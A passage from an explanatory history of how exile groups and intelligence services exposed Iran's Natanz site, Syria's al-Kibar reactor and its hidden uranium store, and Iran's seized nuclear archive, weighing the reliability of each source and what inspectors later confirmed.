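Prior American knowledge of Natanz does not show where the Council got its information, because the two could have learned of the site separately. The Council said that it had used the Mojahedin's network inside Iran. John Negroponte, a former American director of national intelligence, later seemed to agree, crediting "sources inside of Iran who are opposed to the regime". Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, quotes this but regards it as an offhand remark and points out that Negroponte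 did not yet hold that post in 2002. Middle East Quarterly's review of Jafarzadeh's book *The Iran Threat* (2007) treats the disclosure as a sign that the Mojahedin still had supporters in the country, but this reasoning is circular unless one already knows that supporters supplied the information.

Lewis believes that somebody leaked the American findings to the group, though no witness or document has confirmed this. He infers it from the timing, a few weeks after the IAEA briefing, and from the group's mistake about the site's purpose, which he takes as a sign of second-hand information. The mistake seems weak evidence of a leak. An American official who knew enough to leak the location probably also knew that analysts suspected enrichment, which was the most damaging part of the story. A builder or a clerk in Kashan could have known about the contractors and the row with the governor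 without knowing what would go into the halls.

Another theory is that the information came from Israel. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* calls this "widely believed" but gives no source. Some testimony points in this direction. In 2006 Shahriar Ahy, an adviser to the son of Iran's last shah, told the New Yorker that a friendly government had given the information to more than one opposition group. He did not name the government, and he belonged to a rival part of the opposition, which did not want the Mojahedin to take the credit.

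The only documented account is the group's own, and nobody independent has been able to question its contacts. The idea of an American leak is an inference, and the Israeli theory depends on hearsay. The local detail in Jafarzadeh's remarks suggests that somebody in Iran supplied at least part of the information, but that person could have been reporting to an intelligence service, which then passed the information to the exiles.

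### What publication changed

The IAEA had the coordinates by the summer of 2002 but little power to act on them. According to ISIS, Iran's agreement with the agency did not require it to open a new plant to inspectors until six months before nuclear material arrived. In the 1990s the agency had asked governments to declare new plants before building them. Every state with material under safeguards except Iran had agreed, according to the US State Department. Iran could therefore argue that it had not yet broken any rule at Natanz or Arak.

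In September 2002, a month after the press conference, Iran told the IAEA's annual conference that it had long-term plans for nuclear power and the fuel plants to go with it. ElBaradei arranged to visit in December, but Iran postponed the visit until February. On 13 December, the day after CNN reported on the satellite images, the State Department publicly accused Iran of building a secret underground site where it could produce bomb material. An Iranian government spokesman replied that Iran had no hidden nuclear activities. Russia's atomic energy minister, whose ministry was building a power reactor for Iran at Bushehr, said there was no proof that Iran had violated anything, which was true of the evidence then public.

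The United States might have forced the issue without the exiles. It had already briefed the IAEA and, in October, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of governments that coordinates nuclear export controls. But US officials publicly accused Iran only after the pictures had come out, and ISIS had used the Council's directions to find the sites. The Council contributed by giving people without security clearances a way to check the story.

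ElBaradei visited Natanz during his trip to Iran on 21 and 22 February 2003, the Arms Control Association reported. His agency had known the site's location for about eight months, but its spokeswoman, Melissa Fleming, later said he was "quite surprised" by how advanced Iran's work was. Workers had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges in a smaller pilot plant. Iran also agreed that month to declare any new plants as soon as it decided to build them.

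The visit raised the question of how Iran had developed these machines without testing them with uranium gas. Any such test would have used unreported nuclear material and so clearly breached Iran's agreement, whereas building an empty hall did not. In March 2003 the environmental group Bellona quoted an IAEA source as saying the agency had concluded that Iran had run tests at an undisclosed site. An exile group had suggested that the site was a supposed watch factory. This was the workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company, which Jafarzadeh had named in August 2002 as Kala-Electric.

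Inspectors could not take samples there until August, when they found that Iran had rebuilt parts of the site. RFE/RL (2003) quotes Fleming as saying that the alterations might affect the results. At Natanz, however, the inspectors' cloths had already picked up particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come on equipment bought abroad, which contradicted its earlier statement to the agency that it had developed its centrifuges by itself.

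In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge parts for comparison, and the agency concluded that the evidence on balance supported Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium had come from. Some diplomats had taken the particles as a sign that Iran was closer to a bomb than anyone had thought, but they were probably wrong. Still, the particles had shown that Iran's first story was false, and in September 2003 the IAEA's Board of Governors gave Iran until the end of October to explain itself fully.

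Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye Electric, enriched small amounts of uranium with lasers, and separated a little plutonium at a research site in Tehran, all without telling the IAEA. In a November 2003 report, the agency described a pattern of concealment but said there was so far no evidence that this work was part of a weapons programme. Iran suspended enrichment and in December signed the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access. The New York Review of Books traces the pressure for these steps at least partly to the August 2002 disclosures.

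The Board took much longer to draw the formal conclusion. Gerami and Goldschmidt note that the agency had routinely reported earlier violations, by Iraq, Romania and North Korea, to the Security Council as non-compliance, but in Iran's case the Board hesitated for more than two years. It usually decided by consensus, which was hard to reach while governments were divided over the invasion of Iraq. Britain, France and Germany were also negotiating with Iran and did not want to lose the suspension of enrichment. In August 2005 Iran restarted a plant that turns uranium ore concentrate into gas, and on 24 September the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with twelve abstentions. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 4 February 2006, nearly three and a half years after the press conference.

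### The group's later claims

The Council kept announcing sites, and several of its claims in 2003 were accurate. The most valuable was about Kalaye Electric, because Iran's breach had taken place there. In May the group also named two places near Hashtgerd, west of Tehran, as secret enrichment sites. Inspectors who visited in August saw a laser laboratory at one of them, Lashkar Ab'ad, but no sign of uranium enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association. This made the Council's claim about the site look false until October, when Iran admitted that it had carried out laser enrichment there until January and had since dismantled the equipment.

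A third announcement, in July 2003, was less successful. *Iranian Opposition Claims Tehran is Developing Nuclear Weapons* reports Jafarzadeh's claim that Iran had hidden a pilot enrichment plant in a military complex at Kolahdouz, also west of Tehran. Inspectors visited three locations there in October and saw no work they could link to enrichment. The Lashkar Ab'ad case is a reason not to treat that result as final, but Iran never made a similar admission about Kolahdouz. Jafarzadeh also described a uranium plant at Ardekan, which did exist. He expected Iran to finish it in about two years, but it did not open until 2013.

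After that, the group's claims became harder to check or did not hold up. In November 2004 a spokesperson said there were more secret enrichment sites but conceded that the group's own sources had not verified them (Prasad and Cirincione, 2004). The group's officials also said they believed the defence ministry and the Revolutionary Guards were pursuing nuclear weapons without the knowledge of Iran's atomic energy agency. They were right that the defence ministry had done secret work on weapon design. In August 2005 the Council announced that Iran was "95 percent" of the way to a bomb, according to UPI's *Iran Two Years From Atom Bomb* (2005). The Nation's *What the 'Wall Street Journal' and the MEK Get Very Wrong* calls the Mojahedin an unreliable source and cites the group's 2010 claim to have found an enrichment site in tunnels near Abyek. American officials replied that they had known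 of the tunnels for years and had no reason to think them nuclear.

The group was usually more accurate about names, companies and addresses than about what a building was for, and least accurate about how soon Iran would have a bomb. This pattern is consistent with having contacts on the edges of the programme, such as builders, suppliers and office staff, but also with receiving fragments from an intelligence service and guessing the rest.

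The Council's claim about a site called Lavizan-3 had the kind of detail that had made the Natanz announcement convincing. On 24 February 2015 it said that Iran had been enriching uranium with advanced centrifuges since 2008, deep beneath a north-eastern suburb of Tehran (The Washington Times, 2015). It produced satellite images and a photograph of a vault door, supposedly lined with lead to block radiation. The company that occupied the site said it processed passports and identity cards.

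Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, compared the claim with about ten years of satellite images. He found no substation or high-voltage lines, no entrance for lorries, and no patches of melted snow where warm air from an underground hall should have escaped. The ground above the supposed plant had not been disturbed since 2004. He added that a lead door would be pointless, because a few sheets of paper can stop the alpha particles that uranium gives off. In an introduction to Baxter's analysis, Lewis wrote that he and a colleague had found a recent visitor to the site, and that the site was what Iran said it was.

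The missing power lines would rule out a plant the size of Natanz but not a small one, which by R. Scott Kemp's figures could run on one diesel generator. Lewis's visitor was anonymous and might not have seen a concealed basement. The undisturbed ground is much harder to explain away, because digging out a large hall under a suburb would leave visible spoil, machinery or a hole at some point in the years before it opened. At Natanz, the Council had directed people to a place where satellites could see that kind of digging.

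## The files that exposed Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, 2006 to 2026

Satellite images showed the excavation at Natanz, but at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, they showed little more than a large finished building. The American analysts who found it in about 2006 could not tell what it was for. Photographs that Israeli agents copied from a Syrian official's computer revealed its purpose by showing a nuclear reactor under construction. Israel bombed the building in September 2007, before any inspector had visited it, and Syria then buried the remains. The photographs were right about the reactor but did not show where its fuel was. The IAEA learned the fuel's location only in August 2026, after a new Syrian government had told it where to look.

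### What analysts suspected, and what the building hid

The best source on what the United States knew is FAS's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), a transcript of unnamed officials presenting the case to reporters on 24 April 2008. They said that information acquired in 2001 had pointed to dealings between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians. Analysts then went back to older reports that they had not understood, and estimated that the dealings had begun as early as 1997. By 2003 they thought the work was probably nuclear, because of who was involved, but did not know what the work was or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region. They searched satellite images of the area and found the building.

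*The Destruction of Al-Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) draws on press reports and books for a more dramatic history. It says the US National Security Agency noticed an unusual number of telephone calls between North Korea and Al-Kibar in the spring of 2004. That is hard to reconcile with the officials' statement that even in 2005 they knew only the region. Oleson also writes that analysts at Israel's Mossad reported in February 2004 that Syria had a nuclear programme, but the agency's director, Meir Dagan, was sceptical. By mid-2006 Israeli military intelligence had suspicions too, and asked Mossad to investigate.

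A defector may also have contributed. Ali Reza Askari, a general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards and former deputy defence minister, disappeared in December 2006 or February 2007. According to Oleson, he apparently defected to the United States and confirmed that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, with North Korean help and Iranian money. The claim about Iranian money is doubtful, because the officials at the 2008 briefing said they knew of no nuclear connection between Iran and North Korea. If Askari had told them that Iran was paying for a North Korean reactor, they either did not believe him or chose not to disclose it.

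None of this established what the building was. The reactor had never run, so satellites could detect no heat from it. The Syrians had built it in a canyon, behind an earth bank that blocked the view from below. After finishing the main hall, they added thin outer walls and a light false roof, which changed the building's outline and hid its close resemblance to North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The Americans' only good satellite images showed the building after the Syrians had finished the outside.

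Analysts also looked for a large electricity supply, heavy ventilation and, most importantly, a cooling system, but saw none. Syria planned to pump river water up the canyon to an underground tank and return it through a separate pipeline, so the reactor needed no cooling tower. Workers did not finish the visible parts of the pipeline and pump house until early August 2007. Oleson adds that there were no anti-aircraft missiles or obvious guards nearby, and that the building was meant to look like an old Ottoman fort. Iraq had also left its calutron plant at Tarmiya without visible defences.

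### London or Vienna

Mossad took the photographs from a computer belonging to Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. Published accounts disagree about where and when this happened.

*The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012), a New Yorker article based on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials, places the theft in Vienna in the first days of March 2007. Othman was there for a meeting of the IAEA's Board of Governors. While he was out, Mossad agents entered his Vienna home, copied material from his computer and left in less than an hour with about three dozen colour photographs. On 8 March Dagan took the findings to Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert.

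The German magazine Der Spiegel had given a different account in 2009, placing the computer in a London hotel and the theft in late 2006. Oleson mentions the disagreement in a footnote and follows the Vienna version.

If there was only one theft, one of these accounts has both the city and the date wrong. The Vienna date fits Olmert's behaviour better. On 15 February 2007 he asked Turkey's prime minister to find out whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would hold secret peace talks. He would have been less likely to do that if he already had pictures of Assad's reactor. But Mossad could have taken the files in London and needed months to understand them. There could also have been two operations. Oleson says that the agents in Vienna installed software to monitor the computer, so Mossad evidently wanted continued access to it. But neither account describes two thefts, and the American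 evidence does not help, because Israel did not tell Washington about the photographs until April 2007.

So even the country where Mossad obtained the files is uncertain. American officials did not clear this up when they published some of the photographs in 2008. When a reporter asked whether another country's intelligence service had supplied them, an official would say only that the United States had "acquired" them. Anyone outside the intelligence services therefore had to judge the photographs by what they showed.

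### How the Americans tested the photographs

Israel told the American defense secretary, Robert Gates, about the reactor on 18 April 2007, nearly six weeks after Olmert learned of it. President Bush, remembering the failure over Iraq's weapons, ordered his intelligence chiefs to verify the claim. A former official told Makovsky that Bush said, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure".

The photographs showed stages of construction that the finished building now hid. One showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel before workers installed it. A network of small pipes ran around the outside of the liner to carry water that would protect the surrounding concrete from heat. Another photograph showed the top of the vessel before workers poured concrete around a set of vertical tubes. Some of the tubes were for loading fuel, and others were for control rods, which absorb neutrons to slow or stop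 the chain reaction.

These parts showed what type of reactor it was. In a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor, graphite slows the neutrons and carbon dioxide carries away the heat. Like a heavy water reactor, it can run on natural uranium. North Korea had one at Yongbyon, and the officials said that no other country had built one in the previous 35 years. Their side-by-side photographs of the two reactors showed a similar arrangement of tubes.

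That comparison could show what was in the photographs but not where they were taken. Analysts therefore matched the photographs to the building by comparing the windows, doors and holes in the walls with satellite images. In one series, they could follow a route from a crawlspace to a wall, along a ventilation duct and out through a window, then find the same duct and window in a picture taken from above. They also used the dimensions in the photographs to make a three-dimensional computer model.

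According to Makovsky, the US government agency that analyses satellite images judged both sets of pictures valid, as did nuclear experts at the Department of Energy and an outside specialist. The CIA also set up a "red team", a group whose job is to challenge a conclusion. The team decided that "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor".

Analysts also considered more innocent explanations for the building. It had no power lines, so it was not meant to produce electricity. It lacked the fuel tanks and turbines of an oil-fired power station, and no pipes led from it for irrigation or water treatment. It would have been less suitable as a research reactor than facilities Syria already had.

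The best check came after the bombing, when Syria began to demolish the ruins. The light walls and roof had collapsed, but the reinforced concrete inside was harder to remove. Satellites photographed the reactor vessel, the shielded rooms for the heat exchangers and what was probably a pool for spent fuel, all in the same positions as in the computer model. A forger with satellite pictures could have copied the windows of the finished building, but would have had to guess the layout inside.

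North Korea's part was harder to prove. One reporter pointed out that Yongbyon followed the long-public design of Calder Hall, an early British reactor, so Syria might not have needed North Korean advisers. The officials replied with other evidence, including a cargo that had probably gone from North Korea to the site in 2006 and the presence of North Korean nuclear officials in the region in 2007. They also showed an undated photograph of Othman with Chon Chibu, who ran the plant at Yongbyon that made reactor fuel. A car behind them had Syrian number plates, which placed Chon in Syria but not at the reactor. Makovsky says the stolen photographs included North Korean workers at the site, but the officials said they had nothing more compelling than the picture of Othman and Chon.

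### How sure the Americans were

The officials gave a separate level of confidence for each of their conclusions. Later accounts have sometimes run these together.

| Conclusion | When Israel struck, September 2007 | At the briefing, April 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | High |
| Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for about a decade | High | High |
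| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium | Higher than medium |
| The plutonium was for a weapons programme | Low | Low |

The officials believed that Syria wanted a bomb, but rated their confidence "low" because of the physical evidence. "We believe it, but it's low based on the physical evidence", one of them said. The Americans had found no reprocessing plant in the area and had detected no work on a warhead. They had concluded that the reactor was for weapons because they could think of no other reason for Syria to accept the expense and political risk of building it. That inference is reasonable, but it comes from ruling out alternatives, and the stolen photographs contributed to it only by showing what kind of reactor this was.

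The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), released the same day, left out these distinctions. It said that the reactor was not intended for peaceful purposes and that Syria's cover-up had reinforced American confidence in this. At the briefing, a reporter asked whether the rating for weapons had risen since the strike. An intelligence official said it had not, although he thought Syria's behaviour certainly did not weaken the case.

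The rating also mattered to policy. CIA director Michael Hayden had told Bush that al-Kibar was part of a nuclear weapons programme, but that his agency had low confidence in this judgement. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he told Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies "stand up and say it's a weapons program". According to Makovsky, few of Bush's senior advisers had wanted to attack anyway, so the rating may have given him a reason for a decision he was already likely to make.

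### The strike and seven months of silence

On 13 July 2007 Bush told Olmert he preferred to send an envoy to Assad with an ultimatum. Under this plan, the five permanent members of the Security Council would oversee the dismantling of the reactor. Olmert feared that Assad would play for time until the reactor was running, after which bombing it could contaminate the Euphrates. In June an Israeli special forces team had gone within a mile of the building to take pictures and soil samples. Oleson, citing Der Spiegel, says the team was discovered and did not collect convincing evidence.

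Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the building shortly after midnight on 6 September, killing at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

Israel said nothing in public. Its military psychologists had advised that Assad would be less likely to retaliate if he could deny he had lost anything. The advice seems to have been sound, because Syria did not strike back. Assad told the BBC that the Israelis had hit an unused military building, while his ambassador to the United Nations insisted they had hit nothing. In Washington, Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's role, but Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was negotiating with North Korea and persuaded Bush to keep quiet.

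In April 2008 the administration published some of the photographs in a video and briefed the IAEA. An official said it chose that moment because the risk of war had receded, and because it hoped disclosure would press North Korea to account for its nuclear work and help persuade other countries to act against Iran and Syria. These reasons were political, but they do not make the photographs less credible, since analysts had tested the images a year earlier for a president reluctant to act on them.

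The IAEA therefore received the evidence at least a year after Israel had it, and more than seven months after the reactor was destroyed. In 2002 the United States had given the agency the coordinates of Natanz while Iran was still building there. If it had also shared al-Kibar's location before the strike, inspectors could have asked to visit, and a refusal would have been evidence. Israel objected that any warning would let Syria stall or move air defences to the site. Both worries were realistic, but because of the secrecy nobody independent ever saw the reactor intact, and the IAEA spent the next eighteen years trying to establish what had been there.

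### Syria clears the site

The Syrians started work on the ruins almost at once, often at night or under tarpaulins. On 10 October 2007 they blew up what remained of the building, and by the end of the month they had covered the debris with earth. Later they built a light metal building on the same spot and began a pipeline connecting the pumps to a water-treatment plant a few kilometres away. The Americans took the pipeline as an attempt to give the pumps an innocent purpose.

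There were good grounds for scepticism in April 2008. The administration that had been wrong about Iraq was showing pictures of a building that no longer existed, and it would not say where it had got them. Reporters at the briefing asked about the two obvious gaps, the uranium to fuel the reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium. An official agreed that the project "makes no sense" without an extraction plant. When somebody asked where Syria would have found the uranium, he asked a colleague whether they could share anything, and the colleague said no, which leaves it unclear whether they knew.

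Mohamed ElBaradei, still the IAEA's director general, withheld judgment on the American case. According to the American broadcaster VOA, he promised to take the information seriously and "investigate the veracity" of it, and said Syria was obliged to tell the agency about any nuclear facility it planned to build. This was sensible after the forged letters about Niger, which his inspectors had exposed in 2003.

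Syria refused several requests before it let a small team visit for one day in June 2008. Olli Heinonen, who was on the team, told Makovsky that the Syrians had cleaned up the site beforehand. The inspectors' samples still contained particles of uranium that somebody had processed. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs. In 2009 the inspectors also reported finding graphite, which Syria denied.

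Neither finding was conclusive. Graphite fitted the type of reactor in the photographs. The uranium was harder to explain, because the Americans said that Israel had destroyed the reactor before Syria loaded any fuel, and a reactor without fuel would not have left uranium behind. Somebody could have carried traces in from a fuel plant, but in 2008 there was no public evidence that Syria had one. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor.

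### The hidden store

After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government under Ahmed al-Sharaa agreed to give the IAEA access. On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the agency about an undeclared site and invited inspectors to examine it. Rafael Grossi, the current director general, went there in August with a senior team. He said they had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium, and that boxes were scattered around the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026). At a press conference in Damascus on 18 August, he spoke of "a few tons" of nuclear material, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Watchdog finds ‘tons’ of nuclear material in Syria* reported.

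The true amount was much larger. The IAEA put it at about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in a confidential report of 1 September, which news agencies saw. About 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The rods already had their cladding, the metal jacket that seals the fuel.

In late August, inspectors also returned to al-Kibar, where excavation had exposed part of a cooling system that the agency described as "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". The agency concluded that Syria's former rulers had failed to report a reactor under construction, a plant that made the fuel and the place where they stored it. The cautious description of the cooling system would not add much to the 2011 verdict on its own. The fuel is far stronger evidence. In 2008, according to VOA, Syria's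 only nuclear facility under safeguards was a small research centre, so the country had no declared use for 55 tonnes of fuel rods.

Arab News' *IAEA reports 73 tonnes of undeclared Syrian uranium at Deir el-Zour* wrongly dates the inspections to August 2024. *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) and *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Agence France-Presse, in Al-Monitor, 2026) both give August 2026. The earlier date also cannot be right because the same Arab News article says that the new government granted access after Assad's fall. The mistake may come from a separate IAEA visit to some sites in 2024, while Assad was still in power, which Arab News' *Nuclear material from clandestine Syria site to be removed soon, Axios reports* mentions.

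The agency now says Syria has resolved its outstanding questions. On 14 September Grossi called the progress "historic" and credited Syria's cooperation and transparency, as well as the IAEA's work, according to Mohammed (2026), in *غروسي*, a report by Syria's state news agency. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other locations on 19 August, but at the time of the September report they were still awaiting environmental sample results and planned to keep monitoring the excavation at al-Kibar.

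### Who knew about the uranium

Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said in Damascus that his government had declared the material voluntarily, but foreign pressure may also have played a part. In August the American news site Axios reported on a place it called Site 99, where Assad's government had kept nuclear material connected with al-Kibar. Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* suggests that this is the site Syria declared in July. Israeli officials said their forces had bombed its entrances soon after Assad fell, to keep people out. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *US brokers deal for atomic agency to remove ‘dirty bomb’ material*, which also relays Axios, the new Syrian officials did not know the site existed when the Americans raised it with them, and Israel threatened to bomb it if the material stayed there.

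The IAEA has not publicly identified the two sites as the same place. If they are, Israel knew about the store at least a year and a half before the IAEA did, and Syria's government learned of it from Washington before it wrote its letter. An American official told Axios that the material included yellowcake, a uranium powder, which does not quite match the reported IAEA inventory of metal, scrap and waste. But a careless description by the official seems more likely than a second hidden store connected with the same reactor.

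Syria's new rulers may never have heard of it. Few people had known about the reactor even under Assad. Israeli officials believed General Mohammed Suleiman was one of them. He escorted the inspectors at al-Kibar in June 2008, and about six weeks later snipers shot him dead at his weekend house in an operation widely attributed to Israel. No Syrian insider is known to have told inspectors about the uranium in the seventeen years between the bombing and Assad's fall.

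The uranium's future is unsettled. Axios reported an agreement to remove it, but several days later al-Shaibani said it would remain under Syrian control for peaceful purposes. Grossi says this is for Syria to decide and he is concerned with knowing where every gram is. Inspectors have installed cameras.

### What the photographs could not show

The IAEA's findings support the main conclusion that Israeli and American analysts drew from Othman's photographs, that the building held a reactor close to completion. In The Straits Times' *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*, Grossi describes it as "almost completed" and very efficient at producing material for weapons. The photographs were good evidence about the building under construction, much as Vanunu's description was accurate about the plant where he worked.

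The files did not reveal the rest of the programme. Neither inspectors nor the public learned until 2026 that Syria had made the fuel itself, or that it had kept tens of tonnes behind false walls. There had been hints. Chon, whom the Americans identified in the photograph with Othman, ran a fuel plant. Oleson, again relying on Der Spiegel, says that Mossad heard of a ship bringing uranium materials from North Korea in September 2007. Fuel made in Syria could still have started as North Korean uranium, and the published reports on the IAEA's findings do not give the metal's origin. But once the bombing of the reactor had ended the immediate danger, outside governments had less reason to pursue the question in public.

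No one has found the reprocessing plant either. According to Arab News, the IAEA linked one location to "planned reprocessing activities". If that is accurate, it supplies part of what the Americans lacked when they rated their confidence about weapons as low. But evidence of a plan is much weaker than evidence of a plant, and the same article gives the wrong year for the inspections.

Grossi has also not said that Syria was building a bomb. He told reporters that the former government had always denied it and that "intentions cannot be judged". It is hard to think of another reason to hide a reactor that was so well suited to making plutonium and had no power lines. But inspectors in Baghdad in 1991 did not have to infer the purpose of Iraq's programme, because they had a progress report on the weapon itself. Nothing published from Othman's computer is comparable. He ran Syria's atomic energy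 commission, and if anyone in Syria was designing a warhead, someone else may have kept the papers.

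## Iran's nuclear archive, seized in 2018, and what inspectors did with it

Unlike in Syria, Israel obtained papers in Iran about work on a warhead. On the night of 31 January 2018, Mossad agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, most of them about Iranian nuclear weapons work before the mid-2000s. The IAEA later visited some of the places Israel had identified and found particles of processed uranium there.

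Iran calls the papers forgeries. It had said the same of two earlier leaks, and in those cases some people outside Iran agreed.

### The laptop files and the neutron paper

In 2004 the United States obtained a set of Iranian files that supposedly came from a stolen laptop. They described a small uranium conversion plant, tests of explosives and detonators, and changes to the nose of Iran's Shahab-3 missile to carry a new payload. The IAEA called these the "alleged studies" and questioned Iran about them in 2008. Iran said the papers were forged. It did not dispute that some of the information was accurate, but said it concerned civil or conventional military work. The United States had not let inspectors give Iran copies of many of the papers, which made Iran's refusal to discuss them in detail easier to defend.

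The American journalist Gareth Porter has made the fullest case that the files were fabricated or doctored, notably in his 2014 book *Manufactured Crisis*. Citing Karsten Voigt, a former German foreign ministry official, he says they reached German intelligence through a member of the Mojahedin-e Khalq, the exile movement behind the Natanz announcement. Voigt told him that German intelligence officers had doubted the man. Porter suspects that Israel wrote the files. In a rival account, an Iranian businessman collected them for German intelligence, and his wife carried them out of the country after his arrest.

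Porter's best technical argument is that the drawings showed the wrong nose on the missile. They showed the Shahab-3 with its original cone-shaped nose, but in August 2004 Iran tested a version with a quite different nose, which its engineers must have been developing for some time. Porter asks why anyone would have spent 2002 and 2003 fitting a warhead into a nose that Iran was about to abandon. A foreign forger, not knowing about the new nose, would have drawn the old one.

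Olli Heinonen, then the IAEA's head of safeguards, told Porter that the warhead group seemed to have worked separately from the missile programme. That is plausible in a secret project, but he was guessing. Engineers who had not heard about the missile's new nose would have drawn the old one, but so would a forger working from old pictures. The discrepancy therefore does little to show whether the drawings are genuine.

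Other evidence supports the files. In 2011 the IAEA said that more than ten member states had given it information consistent with them, although some of those states may have shared a source. Arnold, Bunn and colleagues note in *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (2019) that in 2002 and 2003 Iran developed fast detonators, which it said were for conventional weapons and the oil industry. This evidence supports the claim that Iran was doing relevant work, but it does not show that every page is authentic, because a forger could have mixed false pages with true ones.

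In December 2009 The Times of London published a short Persian document setting out a four-year plan to work on a neutron initiator, a device that starts a bomb's chain reaction. The document had no date, but the newspaper's intelligence sources placed it in early 2007. If they were right, Iran had been working on a bomb component more than three years after American intelligence thought it had stopped. Porter, citing the former CIA officer Philip Giraldi, reported that American analysts considered the document a forgery. The Institute for Science and International Security analysed the document but urged caution about it.

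Nobody has publicly settled the document's date. The IAEA has since concluded that Iran made neutron sources for testing in 2003, so the document's subject now looks credible. But the document made news because it suggested that Iran was still doing this work in 2007, and the IAEA's conclusion does not show that.

### The break-in

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its enrichment and accept wider inspections in return for sanctions relief. Israeli officials told Arnold and colleagues that Iran began collecting and indexing the records of its old weapons work in 2015 and 2016, as the negotiations were ending. It kept the records in an ordinary-looking warehouse, in shipping containers on trailers that could be driven away immediately, and told very few officials about them.

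Mossad found the warehouse in February 2016, according to *Iran's Nuclear Archive* (Bard, 2020). Bard dates the break-in to January 2017, probably by mistake, since the Belfer Center's summary of the Harvard report puts it in early 2018. The agents cut through 32 safes with torches, according to Ynet's *Mossad welded its way into Iranian nuclear trove warehouse*, which relays a New York Times article. The Times also reported that they first opened the safes with the most important binders. Somebody may therefore have told Mossad which safes held what, but Israel has not said how it learned of the warehouse or its layout.

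Israeli officials think they took about a fifth of the collection. They believe these papers give a reasonably complete picture because some cover how the whole programme was managed. Only Iran has the rest, so nobody else can check whether the officials are right.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the theft on 30 April 2018. He opposed the 2015 agreement and wanted the United States to leave it, and President Trump withdrew eight days later. Israel gave full copies to the United States, Britain, France and the IAEA. Because the papers included detailed weapon designs, the agency first had to limit access to those parts to cleared staff from nuclear-armed states. It received the complete set months after its first briefings.

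### What the papers described

The programme, called Project AMAD, had an approved plan and a budget to make five 10-kiloton nuclear weapons, each somewhat less powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, and to carry out an underground test. At least one document indicates that a committee approved the decision to make the weapons. The committee's members at the time included President Mohammad Khatami, Hassan Rouhani and Ali Shamkhani. Rouhani was president when the archive became public, and Shamkhani was also still powerful. The document does not list the members, so linking these men to the decision depends on knowing who sat on the committee.

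If the papers are genuine, they rule out two explanations of Iran's nuclear work from 1999 to 2003 that could still be argued before 2018: that Iran wanted only the option of building a bomb, or that some military scientists had gone further than their government intended.

The documents also suggest that the IAEA had underestimated Iran's progress. In 2015 the agency concluded that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills. According to the Israeli reading of the archive, by late 2003 Iran had settled on a warhead design, was preparing to manufacture it and was looking for a test site. It still had almost no way to produce the material for a bomb, because hardly any centrifuges were running.

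Some of the archive's most useful information was about what sites already known to governments were for. Israel and the United States knew of a tunnel at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, but had not connected it with nuclear work. The documents identified it as a factory for shaping the uranium parts of weapons. Iran had bought the equipment but not installed it when work stopped. The enrichment plant at Fordow, which Western governments exposed in 2009, also began as part of AMAD and was meant to make weapon-grade uranium, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025).

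Iran had practised making weapon parts mostly with a substitute metal, apparently to avoid leaving traces of uranium, so inspectors might have found nothing even at the right workshop.

The Israeli officials said more than a dozen foreign experts had helped Iran, though Arnold and colleagues saw no sign of help from foreign governments. One document showed money set aside to buy highly enriched uranium abroad. The team saw nothing that identified the intended seller or showed whether Iran ever bought any.

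The archive also contained binders on Iran's dealings with the IAEA. Israeli officials said these included evidence that Iran had sometimes known in advance what inspectors would ask and which sites they wanted to visit. Israel Hayom's *How Mossad stole Iran's nuclear playbook* (2025) emphasises these binders, which it describes as containing methods for hiding work, and evidence of it, from inspectors.

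### Who checked the archive

In January 2019 six researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center, including former American intelligence and nuclear officials, went to Israel to see the papers. The Israeli government had invited them, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Senior intelligence officers briefed them, showed them a few originals as well as copies of some documents and photographs, and gave them copies of a selection. The officers had blurred the details of weapon designs.

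The team acknowledged that it had not seen the whole archive, had no expert in authenticating documents, and included nobody who read Persian. It also could not tell whether the unseen parts contained innocent explanations for some of the work. It still thought there was a "convincing case that the archive is real", because the material was so extensive and detailed and matched public information so closely.

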